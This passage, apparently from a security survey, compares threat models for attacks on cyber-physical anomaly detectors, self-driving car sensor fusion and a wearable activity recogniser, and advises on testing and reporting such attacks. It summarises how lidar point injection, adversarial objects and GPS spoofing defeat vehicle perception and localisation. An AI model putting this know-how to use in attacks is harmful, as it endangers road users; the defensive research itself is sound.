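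An attacker who knows the detector may need less control. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer), white-box attacks completely evaded a wide range of detectors, including ones that don't use neural networks, while altering fewer samples than black-box attacks had.

### Secrets that a defender can replace

A defender can't easily stop an attacker from learning how a plant works, but can add something new for the attacker to discover. The methods below differ in what they let the attacker know.

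| Method | What the attacker may know | What must stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The process and the detector | The current random signal |
| Changing parameters | Every possible setting and how likely each sequence is | The current setting, the commands and the true readings |
| Secret control policy | The process equations, the readings and the detection method | How the controller responds to readings |
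| Active exposure | The process, the controller and the alarm threshold | Small additions to the commands |

A watermark is a small random signal that the defender adds to the commands. Live sensors respond to the current watermark, while a recording contains the response to an old one. Suppose the residual, calculated without allowing for the watermark, is

r_k = d_k + e_k,

where d_k is the watermark, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and e_k is noise with a standard deviation of 1. For live readings, the average of d_k r_k is close to s². For a replay it is close to zero, because the old watermark has nothing to do with the new one.

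The defender needs enough readings to tell the two apart. For s² to be four standard errors above zero, the number is

n = 16(1 + s²)/s²,

which gives 80 readings for s = 0.5 and about 1,600 for s = 0.1. A weaker watermark disturbs the process less but takes longer to reveal a replay. Tian and colleagues add that such methods often need a trusted sender and receiver. The wearable recogniser couldn't use a watermark of this kind at all, since it doesn't control how the wearer moves.

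### Changing the system's parameters

Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016), in *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, propose that the defender change the process itself by switching between several versions of its equations in a random order. The order is generated from a secret seed that only the defender and the plant hold. The attacker knows all the versions but not which one is in use.

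For example, suppose a quantity falls by half at each step under one setting and by a third under the other. The plant is using the second setting, and the true readings are 9, 6 and 4. An attacker wants the starting value to look like 13 but wrongly guesses the first setting, and so adds 4, 2 and 1 to the readings. The defender receives 13, 8 and 5. From 13, the second setting should give 8.67 and 5.78, so the defender knows that this sensor's readings are false without comparing them with any other sensor's.

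If the defender can identify each false sensor on its own, it needs less redundancy. To correct s false sensors, the system only has to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors, rather than any 2s. Weerakkody and Sinopoli prove that, without noise, the defender will identify with probability 1 any sensor that the attacker keeps falsifying. This requires that the settings differ enough and that the defender keeps switching between them unpredictably, holding each one long enough for a wrong guess to show. With noise, the guarantee is only that an attack can't make the estimation error grow without limit unless the residuals also do.

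The proof assumes that the attacker can't see the true readings. In the example, an attacker who could see them would multiply each by 13/9 and send 13, 8.67 and 5.78, which fit the second setting exactly, even if the attacker didn't know the setting. The defender also needs a plant whose behaviour can be changed safely, and Weerakkody and Sinopoli do not address how the controller would adapt.

### Keeping the control policy secret

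*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the process equations, the readings and the detection method, but not the controller's policy. The process follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_{t+1}, where w is noise, and the controller sends the command u_t = Fx_t. The attacker knows A and B but not F, so it doesn't know the matrix A_c = A + BF, which describes how the controlled system behaves.

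If z_t is the state as the controller receives it, their test signal simplifies to

T_t = ½[A_c z_{t−1} − z_t − (A_c − I)z_{t−2}].

The detector raises an alarm if the length of T_t exceeds a threshold based on an upper limit for the noise. Without an attack, T_t equals −½[w_t + (A_c − I)x_{t−2}], which is small if the noise is weak and the system stays near its resting point. Das and colleagues prove a limit on the false-alarm rate for readings that follow two unattacked ones. They also prove that the detector rarely misses an attack whose combined effect on T_t exceeds the threshold by a large enough margin.

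The policy may not stay secret for long. In normal operation each state is roughly A_c times the one before, so an attacker who can see the readings can estimate A_c from them. If a one-dimensional system's readings are 8, 4 and 2, A_c is probably about 0.5. The proof about missed attacks would still hold, because it depends on the size of the attack, but knowing A_c would help an attacker design a smaller attack. Das and colleagues explicitly leave out attackers who stay below the threshold and still do serious damage.

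In simulations of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the method performed about as well as a CUSUM test with a watermark. The simulated version subtracts the current residual from the average of the last 20, so any amount that an attack adds equally to all 20 cancels out. An attacker who introduced a constant offset gradually might therefore escape this test, and such an offset can do great harm in a system where errors accumulate.

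### Exposing an attacker who knows the threshold

Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the process, the controller, the limits on the noise and the alarm threshold. The attacker can use this knowledge to simulate the system and send false readings that never trigger the ordinary detector. The defender makes small additions to the commands. The attacker's simulation doesn't include them, so the false readings gradually drift from what the real system would produce.

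To notice the drift, the defender needs some sensors that the attacker can't alter. At each step, the defender uses them to work out the range of readings that an uncompromised sensor could give. If a suspect sensor's reading falls outside that range, the reading must be false. The defender chooses the additions that, within a size limit, should separate the ranges of true and false readings fastest.

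In the drone simulation, the attacker falsified readings from the satellite receiver and the laser scanner, while the motion sensor and barometer remained secure. The chi-squared detector raised no alarm as the drone left its course. When the defender added signals to the drone's commands, it detected the false satellite readings after 17 steps (1.7 seconds) and the false scanner readings after 46 steps (4.6 seconds). It detected a stronger version of the attack after only 7 and 14 steps, respectively, because larger errors diverge from the true values sooner.

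The additions could change the drone's acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared along each axis, about a fifth of gravity and more than some flights could tolerate. The defender also began the search only after the detector's outputs looked suspicious, and already knew which sensors to trust. An attacker who could read the actual commands would see the additions, include them in the simulation and adjust the false readings to match.

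## Comparing the assumptions behind attacks on self-driving cars

A self-driving car uses its sensors mainly for perception and localisation. Perception finds nearby vehicles, people and obstacles, mostly with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Localisation works out where the car is, usually from satellite positioning, inertial sensors that measure the car's own motion, and lidar scans matched to a stored map. Engineers use fusion for both, and security researchers have often assumed that fusion also protects the car, because an attacker who deceives one sensor still has to deal with the others.

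Four studies tested that assumption, and each found an attack that worked. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented a single object that neither sensor detects. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described an attack that adds false points to the lidar data and requires no knowledge of the model. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used printed patches to deceive only the camera. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) falsified the position given by satellite navigation.

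| | Cao and colleagues | Hallyburton and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car misses an object in its lane | The car sees a false object, or misses or misplaces a real one | The car misses one object, or everything near a patch | The car leaves the road or enters the oncoming lane |
| Control | The shape of one object, which affects camera and lidar | Lidar only, up to 200 false points | Camera only | Satellite position only |
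| Observation | Camera and lidar recordings of the road, made beforehand | The lidar's pulses and the rough position of another car | Camera and lidar recordings of the target or scene, made beforehand | The car's position, live, by following it |
| Model knowledge | Complete | None | Complete | None, but can practise on the same model of car |
| Type of fusion | Fixed rules combine separate detections | Several learned designs, and one that combines separate detections | A network mixes camera and lidar features | A filter weights each position by its uncertainty |
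| Test | Recorded scenes, simulator, scale model, lidar on a real vehicle | Recorded scenes, simulator, stationary hardware | Recorded scenes, simulator, photographs | Recorded drives, simulator |
| Main result | 91–100% success | Nearly all cars 15–40 metres away were "attackable" | Target's detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156 | At least 97% (off road) and 91% (oncoming lane) |

Two attackers need no knowledge of the model, but one has to place false points in a car's lidar data, and the other has to follow the car and track its position precisely.

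### What each study counts as a success

Cao and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the camera model and the lidar model both miss the object, in which case no rule for combining their detections could recover it. They tested each object in 100 recorded driving scenes, and the system had detected the normal version in all of them. It missed the adversarial traffic cone and bench every time, and the toy car 91% to 97% of the time.

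Hallyburton and colleagues count a car as attackable if the system detected a false object in at least one of the combinations they tried of distance and number of false points. If an attacker had 20 combinations to choose from and each had an independent 10% chance of working, 88% of cars would count as attackable. Real combinations aren't independent, but an attacker who has to pick one in advance will still have a lower success rate than the percentage of cars counted as attackable.

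Cheng and colleagues measured their attack on a chosen object by the average confidence with which the model detected it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model ignores anything below 0.3, so an average of 0.156 suggests that the target usually disappeared. They don't report a success rate, so we can't tell in what share of frames this happened. They tested six fusion models, but with only one target vehicle in one recorded drive. The result for the patch on the road also comes from one scene, in which the car was waiting at a traffic light.

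Shen and colleagues count an attack begun at a given moment as successful if it pushes the car far enough sideways within the time allowed. The 97% and 91% are the lowest success rates on any of six recorded drives when the attack could last two minutes. However, they chose the attack's settings separately for each drive, after seeing which worked best. They got better estimates of what an attacker could expect by choosing the settings on four drives and testing them on a fifth. Average success was then 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

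### Deceiving both sensors at once

Fusion can correct a wrong sensor reading only if another sensor is right. A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera but barely affects lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar may not help fool the camera. Cao and colleagues instead changed the object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the lidar returns. Their compromised set therefore contains every sensor that the system uses to detect the object, so counting uncompromised sensors can't help.

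The attacker needs detailed calculations to find the right shape, because random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. Success with the cone also fell from 100% to 76% when the attacker could move each point on its surface only a quarter as far.

An attacker may not need complete knowledge of the models. Objects designed to attack one combination of camera and lidar models worked on another about 75% of the time. But the four combinations came from only two camera models and two lidar models, so two-thirds of the possible transfers kept one model the same. Both lidar models were also versions of the same system, Baidu's Apollo. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system might do considerably worse.

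### How one sensor can spoil the shared features

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, which seems to matter less than the lidar. On a standard dataset, five of their fusion models had an average precision (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.65 to 0.70. Versions that used only lidar reached 0.58 to 0.69, while the three camera-only versions for which they give figures reached 0.23 to 0.36. Given this gap, one might expect the lidar data to compensate for a deceived camera.

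These models combine the two sensors' features before making a prediction, so an extreme camera value can outweigh the lidar, much as an extreme ankle reading could outweigh a hidden one in the earlier toy model.

In a simplified version, a fused feature is c = 0.2a + 0.8b, where a comes from the camera and b from the lidar, and the model detects a car whenever c is above 0.5. Normally a and b are both 1. If the camera fails and a drops to 0, c is still 0.8 and the model detects the car. But if the attacker can push a down to −2, c falls to 0.4 and the model misses the car, even though the lidar reading hasn't changed, because the equation includes no check on whether a is plausible given b. A small weight protects against ordinary failures, which stay within the usual range, but not against an input designed to produce an extreme value. The accuracy a model loses without a sensor is therefore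 a poor guide to what an attacker can do with that sensor.

The patches on the road had much less consistent effects than the patches on a target. They cut average precision from 0.82 to 0.35 on one fusion model and from 0.89 to 0.55 on another, but changed it by no more than 0.012 on the other four. Fusion alone doesn't clearly explain why those four resisted the attack, because a camera-only model was unaffected too. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the model that processes images. The two vulnerable models use a transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture, so a patch on the road can affect how the model detects a pedestrian several metres away. The camera-only model and at least three of the four resistant fusion models use a network that concentrates on neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained one of the vulnerable models with that kind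 of network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

Cheng and colleagues did not test late fusion, but they expect the outcome to depend on how much weight the system gives each sensor. Cao and colleagues tested late-fusion systems, but attacked both sensors. Neither study shows that a camera patch alone would defeat Apollo, which uses late fusion.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and finds that few target sensor fusion. It argues that late fusion is vulnerable when an attacker deceives several sensors independently, and that attackers can also target the rules for settling disagreements between sensors.

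### Staying consistent with the honest sensor

The attacker in Hallyburton and colleagues' study can't interfere with the camera but can still fool the system, because a single camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. If a real car is 25 metres ahead, false lidar points 7 metres behind it lie in the same direction, and the system may match them to the car in the image. This works within a region called a frustum, a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance.

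This is a version of the invisible injection described earlier. The camera measures direction but not distance, so the system relies on its one other sensor for distance. A false distance therefore doesn't conflict with the camera data.

The attacker must know roughly where the real car is and be able to send a signal to the lidar. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a vehicle, which earlier attacks required. In one example, the system placed the car where 20 false points were, despite 238 genuine ones. The attack could also hide the real car. At 35 metres, at least one placement of the false points did this about half the time on six of the seven models in the main experiment.

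False points placed without regard to the camera did much worse. They generally succeeded under 5% of the time on three of the four learned fusion models. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. The difference shows that consistency with the camera matters, but comparing "under 5%" with "nearly all" overstates the effect, because the first is a success rate and the second is the share of cars for which at least one placement worked.

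Estimating distance from the camera image as well as the lidar should make this attack harder. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*, Hallyburton and Pajic tested two defences against an attacker inside the lidar's data stream, who can read the lidar points and change their distances but cannot see data from the other sensors. The first defence scored separately how well each sensor supported a detected object. It reduced the number of false objects in an ordinary attack but remained vulnerable to false points placed in line with a real car. The second defence estimated distances from the camera image, tracked objects separately with each sensor and only then combined the results. It did better against those points.

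### How a safeguard can reject the honest sensor

The localisation system that Shen and colleagues attacked uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the car's position and corrects it with each new measurement. In one dimension, a measurement z changes the estimate x to

x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the current estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. A confident filter has a small P and hardly moves. Under the chi-squared test described earlier, the system treats a measurement as an outlier if

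(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.84,

which limits how far a false satellite position can be from the current estimate.

A false position can move the estimate further when the system is less confident in that estimate. Suppose the satellite measurement has a variance of 0.09 square metres. If P, the variance of the estimate, is 0.01 square metres, a false position can be at most 0.62 metres from the estimate and moves it by 6 centimetres. If P rises to 0.09, the limit is 0.83 metres and the estimate moves by 42 centimetres, almost seven times as far.

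In normal conditions, the lidar soon corrects such an error, because it supplies five positions for every one from the satellite receiver. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false positions in ten-second stretches of a real drive. In 76% of the stretches, even these couldn't shift the estimated position 0.9 metres sideways, the minimum needed for the car to leave a local road.

In 14% of the stretches, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. The filter and the lidar were both unusually uncertain, so false satellite positions moved the estimate faster than the lidar could correct it. Once the estimate was far enough from the truth, the correct lidar readings failed the outlier test, which is meant to reject bad measurements, and stopped correcting it. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

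It never appeared in simulated data without sensor noise, where the error stayed below 8 centimetres. A tester who used only such data would have concluded that the system was safe.

The figures of 76% and 97% can both be true because the second attacker has two minutes instead of ten seconds. If each ten-second stretch had an independent 24% chance of being vulnerable, the chance of at least one vulnerable stretch in two minutes would be about 96%. The stretches aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a threat model has to specify how long the attacker can keep trying.

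The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, but can infer part of the filter's internal state from the car's movement. The car steers to correct an apparent error, so someone following it can see when a small false offset starts to have an unusually large effect, and increase the offset then. Attacks that didn't wait for this moment, or didn't increase the offset, succeeded at most 14% of the time on the drive where the full attack reached 98%.

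### Where fusion and tracking help

Three of the studies compare a planned attack with a cruder one that has the same control over the sensors.

| Attack | Crude version | Planned version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reshaped traffic cone | 8% (random changes in shape) | 100% |
| False lidar points, three fusion models | Generally under 5% (ignoring the camera) | Some placement worked on nearly all cars at 15–40 metres |
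| False satellite position, leaving the road | 3.7% (random errors) | 98% |

Fusion protects well against the attacks in the middle column, so a defender who expects only those could reasonably rely on it. The attacks in the last column require the attacker to know or observe more, such as the model's parameters, another car's position or the victim's movement in its lane.

Perception systems also track objects over time. The tracker predicts where an object should be next and rejects detections that don't fit, so a false object that appears in one frame has little effect. An attacker therefore has to move the false object believably. Hallyburton and colleagues showed that this is possible in two constructed examples. In the first, they injected ten clusters of points over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision about a second later. In the second, five clusters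 over one second made a car ahead seem to be speeding away, which could lead the victim to accelerate towards it. These examples don't show how often a tracker would be fooled.

Tracking doesn't help if the system never detects the object. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, both sensors missed the altered cone in every frame. The simulated car hit it in all 100 runs, but stopped for a normal cone every time. A separate radar-based emergency brake might have prevented some of the crashes, although the researchers cite a study in which the emergency brakes on popular cars failed to prevent crashes 60% of the time.

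### From simulation to the road

None of the four studies carried out a complete attack on a self-driving car in motion. Each tested some of the steps.

Cao and colleagues drove a vehicle with lidar around a 3D-printed object, and the lidar model missed it in 107 of 108 frames. The model also missed a plain box of the same size in 15 of 99 frames, so not every miss can be attributed to the attack. They tested both sensors together only on a scale model, where the system failed to detect the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the normal cone at one.

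Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points at chosen distances behind a real car, but the attacking device and the victim's lidar were both stationary. In the dangerous cases, the victim is moving and the attacker would have to keep the device aimed at it. The researchers' simulated attack on Apollo made the car brake suddenly, but they altered recorded data, calculated Apollo's response and then played that response back, so the sensors weren't reacting to the attack as it happened.

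Cheng and colleagues photographed a printed patch and three pedestrians, then put the photographs into 30 frames of an existing recording. The pedestrians' average detection score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The lidar data came from the existing recording, which showed a similar scene, so the camera and lidar never recorded the same event. In a separate test on recorded data, the patch on the road had almost no effect from 10 metres away, so it threatens a car waiting at a junction more than one approaching at speed.

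Shen and colleagues used recorded drives, in which the car can't respond to the attack. When they calculated how Apollo's steering would have changed the sensor data, the attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 98% to 97% for forcing the car off the road and from 97% to 94% for forcing it into the oncoming lane. The attack also worked in two simulated scenarios with all of Apollo running. Apollo's was the only production-grade localisation system available to them, so the results may not apply to other companies' cars.

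Real-world testing is still limited. Khan, Islam and Hasan list this among the field's main weaknesses, and they demonstrated their own attack, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar points, only in simulation.

### What newer sensors change

False lidar points are easiest to place when the attacker can predict the sensor's pulses. Hallyburton and colleagues relied on techniques that exploit this predictability, but many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that these sensors are vulnerable in different ways. An attacker can, for example, remove real objects from the data by flooding the sensor with pulses, without matching its timing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which none of the newer protections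 prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

The finding that an outsider can corrupt lidar data has therefore held up. The result about points that agree with the camera may not carry over, because flooding scrambles the lidar data instead of adding a believable object. Fusion may work better against flooding, since the camera would still show the pedestrian. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), sudden changes in point density also tend to reveal such interference.

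According to the same study, placing false points from outside the sensor takes precise aim, close timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which are difficult with a moving car. Its threat model is instead malicious software inside the lidar. This attacker does not have to keep aiming at the car but must first get the software into the sensor, so a defender would need to protect the supply chain and software updates rather than watch for lasers.

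The localisation study also favoured the defender by assuming that the lidar data was always trustworthy, an assumption that newer work weakens. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked lidar localisation on real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, with all three algorithms they tried. These algorithms relied on lidar, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a system that also used satellite positioning. But an attacker who can spoof the lidar may not have to wait for lidar localisation to become uncertain.

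Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as another check, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a combination of camera and radar against eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, none of which requires model knowledge. It simulates the attacks on recorded data, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could produce the same changes on a road.

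Inertial sensors are a more promising check on false positions, because a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't change how they measure the car's motion. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, a 2026 follow-up, Nagata, Koide and colleagues report that conventional lidar attacks on localisation often fail in cities and indoors, where there are many features to match. They designed a stronger attack that succeeds there far more often. They could detect even this attack, and limit the resulting drift, by comparing the position estimated from lidar with the motion measured by the inertial sensors.

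## Running the tests and reporting the results

The threat-model form describes one attacker, but a system with several devices has many possible attackers, and few testers can run a full attack for each. Testers can skip many of these attacks because the result for one attacker often determines the results for others. The same reasoning also identifies attacks that are too weak to be useful tests.

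### Seventy-eight attackers on three devices

Suppose a tester of the wearable recogniser fixes the attacker's goal, budget and timing, and varies the other main entries on the form:

- **Control:** any one, two or all three of the devices.
- **Observation:** live readings from the compromised devices only, or from all three devices.
- **Model knowledge:** nothing, the model's design, or an exact copy.
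- **Subject knowledge:** recordings of other people, or those plus recordings of the wearer.

There are seven ways to choose the compromised devices, which gives 7 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 84 combinations. An attacker who holds all three devices sees every channel at either level of observation, so six of these combinations are duplicates. Removing them leaves 78 distinct attackers.

Each level includes everything in the level below it, so an attacker with at least as much in every entry is at least as strong. With luck, two tests are therefore enough to cover all 78 attackers. Suppose the tester considers a success rate above 10% unacceptable. The first test uses the weakest attacker who controls the ankle device. This attacker sees only that device, knows nothing about the model and has no recordings of the wearer. If this attacker exceeds 10%, so can the 41 others who control the ankle device, alone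 or with other devices. The second test uses the strongest attacker without the ankle device, who controls the chest and wrist devices and has the most knowledge and observation. If this attacker stays below 10%, the 35 weaker attackers without the ankle device should too.

A successful attack is more reliable evidence than a failed one because every stronger attacker could also use it, even if the tester designed it clumsily. A failed attack rules out weaker attackers only if it was close to the best possible attack, so testers should put the most effort into designing attacks for the strongest attackers who seem likely to fail.

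Two tests can show which attackers pass the 10% limit, but not how much each assumption matters. To measure how much an exact copy of the model helps, for example, the tester has to compare two attackers who differ only in whether they have one.

### Which attackers to test first

A tester with limited time might start with the attackers a real system is most likely to face. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to the model itself and could submit inputs, which is the access needed for a white-box evasion attack. Another 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box attack.

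About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most black-box attacks in the comparison needed. A tester could therefore test with no queries, 100 queries and unlimited queries. Adding these three levels would increase the grid from 78 attackers to 182, rather than tripling it to 234, because an attacker with an exact copy learns nothing by querying the original.

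The survey covers the access that companies grant across many industries. It doesn't measure how often someone breaks into a wearable or steals a model, so it is better evidence about query limits than about compromised devices.

Evidence about actual attacks suggests that attackers tend to use simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, about 9,000 in one month. Most were unlike the detector's training data, and some used decades-old tricks. They acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers never use gradients, and an incident database can contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

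*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, often with no clear reason for a criminal to do the same. For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense* reports the view that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

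The test plan should therefore include some crude attacks, which take little effort to run. For the ankle device, these could be switching it off, repeating its last reading and sending a recording of a stranger walking. If one of them beats a carefully designed attack that uses the same access, the designed attack needs more work.

### When a stronger attacker does worse

Sah and Ghasemzadeh's transfer study contains a clear example of a weak attack. They first ran their attacks on the source model, which the attacker knew completely, and then on other models. The table shows how often the model trained on waist-phone recordings output "sitting" under each attack.

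| Method | Budget 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One step | 8.62% | 3.82% | 1.02% | 0.55% |
| Basic iterative, 50 steps | 64.83% | 92.39% | 99.02% | 99.95% |
| Saliency map | 45.10% | 49.02% | 52.00% | 35.68% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.9 can make any change that a budget of 0.1 permits, so the best possible success rate can't fall as the budget grows. The one-step figures fall because the method is weak, and the 50-step figures confirm that the model was not robust.

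The one-step method can overshoot because it uses the whole budget at once. Suppose a model outputs "sitting" only when a reading is between 1 and 2, and the true reading is 0. With a budget of 3, the method moves the reading to 3 and fails, although a step of 1.5, which the budget also allows, would have succeeded.

The success rate in the Carlini-Wagner row is the same at every budget, which suggests that the budget didn't limit the attack. For an unlimited attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead, since the success rate should always be close to 100%.

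No method made the model trained on three-device recordings output "sitting". The one-step method hardly worked on its own source model, so its failure is almost no evidence about transfer. The 50-step method's success rate fell from 99.95% on its source model to zero on this one, which is much better evidence that its attacks didn't transfer.

Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks based on the same logic. Many small steps should beat one large step, an attack with the model's gradients should beat one without them, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference once an attack has converged. But these checks apply to the model that the attack was designed on. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's untargeted transfer from daily life to waist phone, the one-step method reached 82.5% at the largest budget, compared with 55.1% for the 50-step method. This result isn't necessarily an error,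 since neither method used the waist-phone model's gradients.

Another of their checks needs changing for an attacker who controls only some of the channels. With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole input with an example of the desired class. An attacker who controls only the ankle channels can't do this, since the other 14 stay as they were, so the attack may fail even if the program works correctly. The tester can first give the attack program all 23 channels and an unlimited budget. If the attack still fails, the program is faulty. Otherwise, the tester can restrict it to the ankle channels and run the real test.

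Software can also make a successful attack look like a failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that four popular attack libraries returned the last input the attack tried, even when an earlier one had succeeded. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used one of these libraries, CleverHans, so some of their figures for iterative attacks may be too low. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on image models and scored each by how close it came, across all budgets, to the best result any of them achieved. One attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

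Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks. AutoAttack is less suitable for an attacker who has only a surrogate. Pintor and colleagues point out that it returns the original input when it fails to fool the model it is attacking. A tester who sends that input to the target will record a failed transfer, even though AutoAttack produced no altered input to transfer.

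If a stronger attacker still does worse than a weaker one after these checks, and the gap is too large to be chance, the tester can run the weaker attacker's attack for the stronger attacker and report the better of the two results.

### Controls

Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much of the attack's success comes from its design rather than its size. The noise must affect the same channels as the attack and be equally large. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is too small, with only about 58% of the Euclidean length of a one-step attack that moves every reading by ε. Randomly adding either ε or −ε to each reading gives noise of the same length as the attack.

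Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each input, to see whether any of them succeeds where the designed attack failed. This helps find faults in an attack, but the best of 10,000 tries is not a fair control for a blind attacker, who couldn't tell which try had worked.

Testers also need to measure accuracy without an attack as a control. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting it alongside robust accuracy as standard practice. Suppose a recogniser classifies 90% of windows correctly without an attack and 60% under attack. Its error rate under attack is 40%, but the attack caused only 30 percentage points of that, equal to a third of the windows it classified correctly without the attack. For a targeted attack, the tester should report how often the model outputs the attacker's chosen activity without an attack.

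Attackers being compared should have the same perturbation budget and the same amount of data, unless the comparison is about one of these. How much computing time to allow depends on the aim. For ranking attack methods, it is fair to give every attack the same number of calls to the model, as Cinà and colleagues do. For testing a system, Carlini and colleagues argue for many steps, because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A tester can meet both aims by running every attack until more steps stop helping. But queries to the victim's own system belong in the threat model, because the owner can limit them.

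A success rate at a single budget can also mislead, as the surrogate attacks on handwritten digits showed. Plotting the success rate against budget avoids this problem.

### Six windows in a minute

A tester needs to know how much independent data a success rate is based on. In the recordings that Kurniawan and colleagues used, a typical activity lasts about a minute per person (61.44 seconds, or 3,072 readings at 50 a second). The recogniser uses windows of 500 readings, so only six fit without overlapping. Starting each window slightly after the last produces many more from the same minute, but neighbouring windows then share most of their readings.

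| Start of each new window | Windows from 3,072 readings | Apparent margin of error for a 60% success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading later | 2,573 | ±2 points |
| 250 readings later | 11 | ±29 points |
| 500 readings later (no overlap) | 6 | ±39 points |

The margins use the usual 95% formula, which treats every window as independent and is only rough for small numbers. In the top row, neighbouring windows share 499 of their 500 readings, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. The ±2 points is therefore too narrow, and the real uncertainty is much closer to the margin in the bottom row.

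Kurniawan and colleagues report 3,072 for most combinations of person and activity, and describe it as the amount of data they extracted with a sliding window. This is exactly the number of readings in 61.44 seconds, which suggests they counted readings rather than windows.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh's figures for the same recordings support this. They left out one activity, jumping, and cut the rest into 5,133 windows of 128 readings. If each window overlapped the last by half, which they cite as good practice, the windows would cover about 328,500 readings. Kurniawan and colleagues' counts for the same 11 activities add up to 332,802, just over 1% more.

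The two victims provided about 12 separate windows for a typical activity and only four for jumping. The attack that always turned "raising the arms" into "bending the knees" had 2,867 readings from one victim and 2,765 from the other, enough for ten separate windows in total. The attack clearly worked on those two people, but ten windows are too few to distinguish a 100% success rate from a 90% one.

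### Keeping people apart

Overlap between windows is more harmful when a tester splits them at random between training and testing, because almost identical windows then end up in both sets. Scheurer and colleagues describe earlier research in which this inflated the accuracy of activity recognisers. Testers can avoid the problem by splitting the data by person or by recording before cutting any windows.

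An attack test needs at least three separate groups of people: one to provide the recogniser's training data, one to provide the attacker's data and one to be the victims. In Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment, the three or five people whose data the estimator used were among the eight whose data trained the recogniser, so the attacker had some of the recogniser's training data. An attacker who had recorded only other people might have done worse.

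If the threat model gives the attacker recordings of the victim, they should come from a different session than the test data. If each activity was recorded for only a minute, the tester could give the attacker the first half and test on the second, but each half would contain just three separate windows.

Testing more windows from the same people is no substitute for testing more people. An attack that failed on all ten victims in a study might still work on about a quarter of all wearers, because if it did, ten people chosen at random would all be resistant about 5% of the time. Results for each person are also worth reporting, because an average success rate of 50% could mean that the attack works half the time on everyone or every time on half the people.

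### Reporting the results

A report should include the completed threat-model form, the settings of every attack and the results of the controls. Code helps others find mistakes, but it had been released for only half of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed.

The cost of an attack also matters, but only three of those papers gave it in money. Query counts are a poor substitute. In a contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, yet the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. A report could therefore include the hours of expert work as well as the number of queries.

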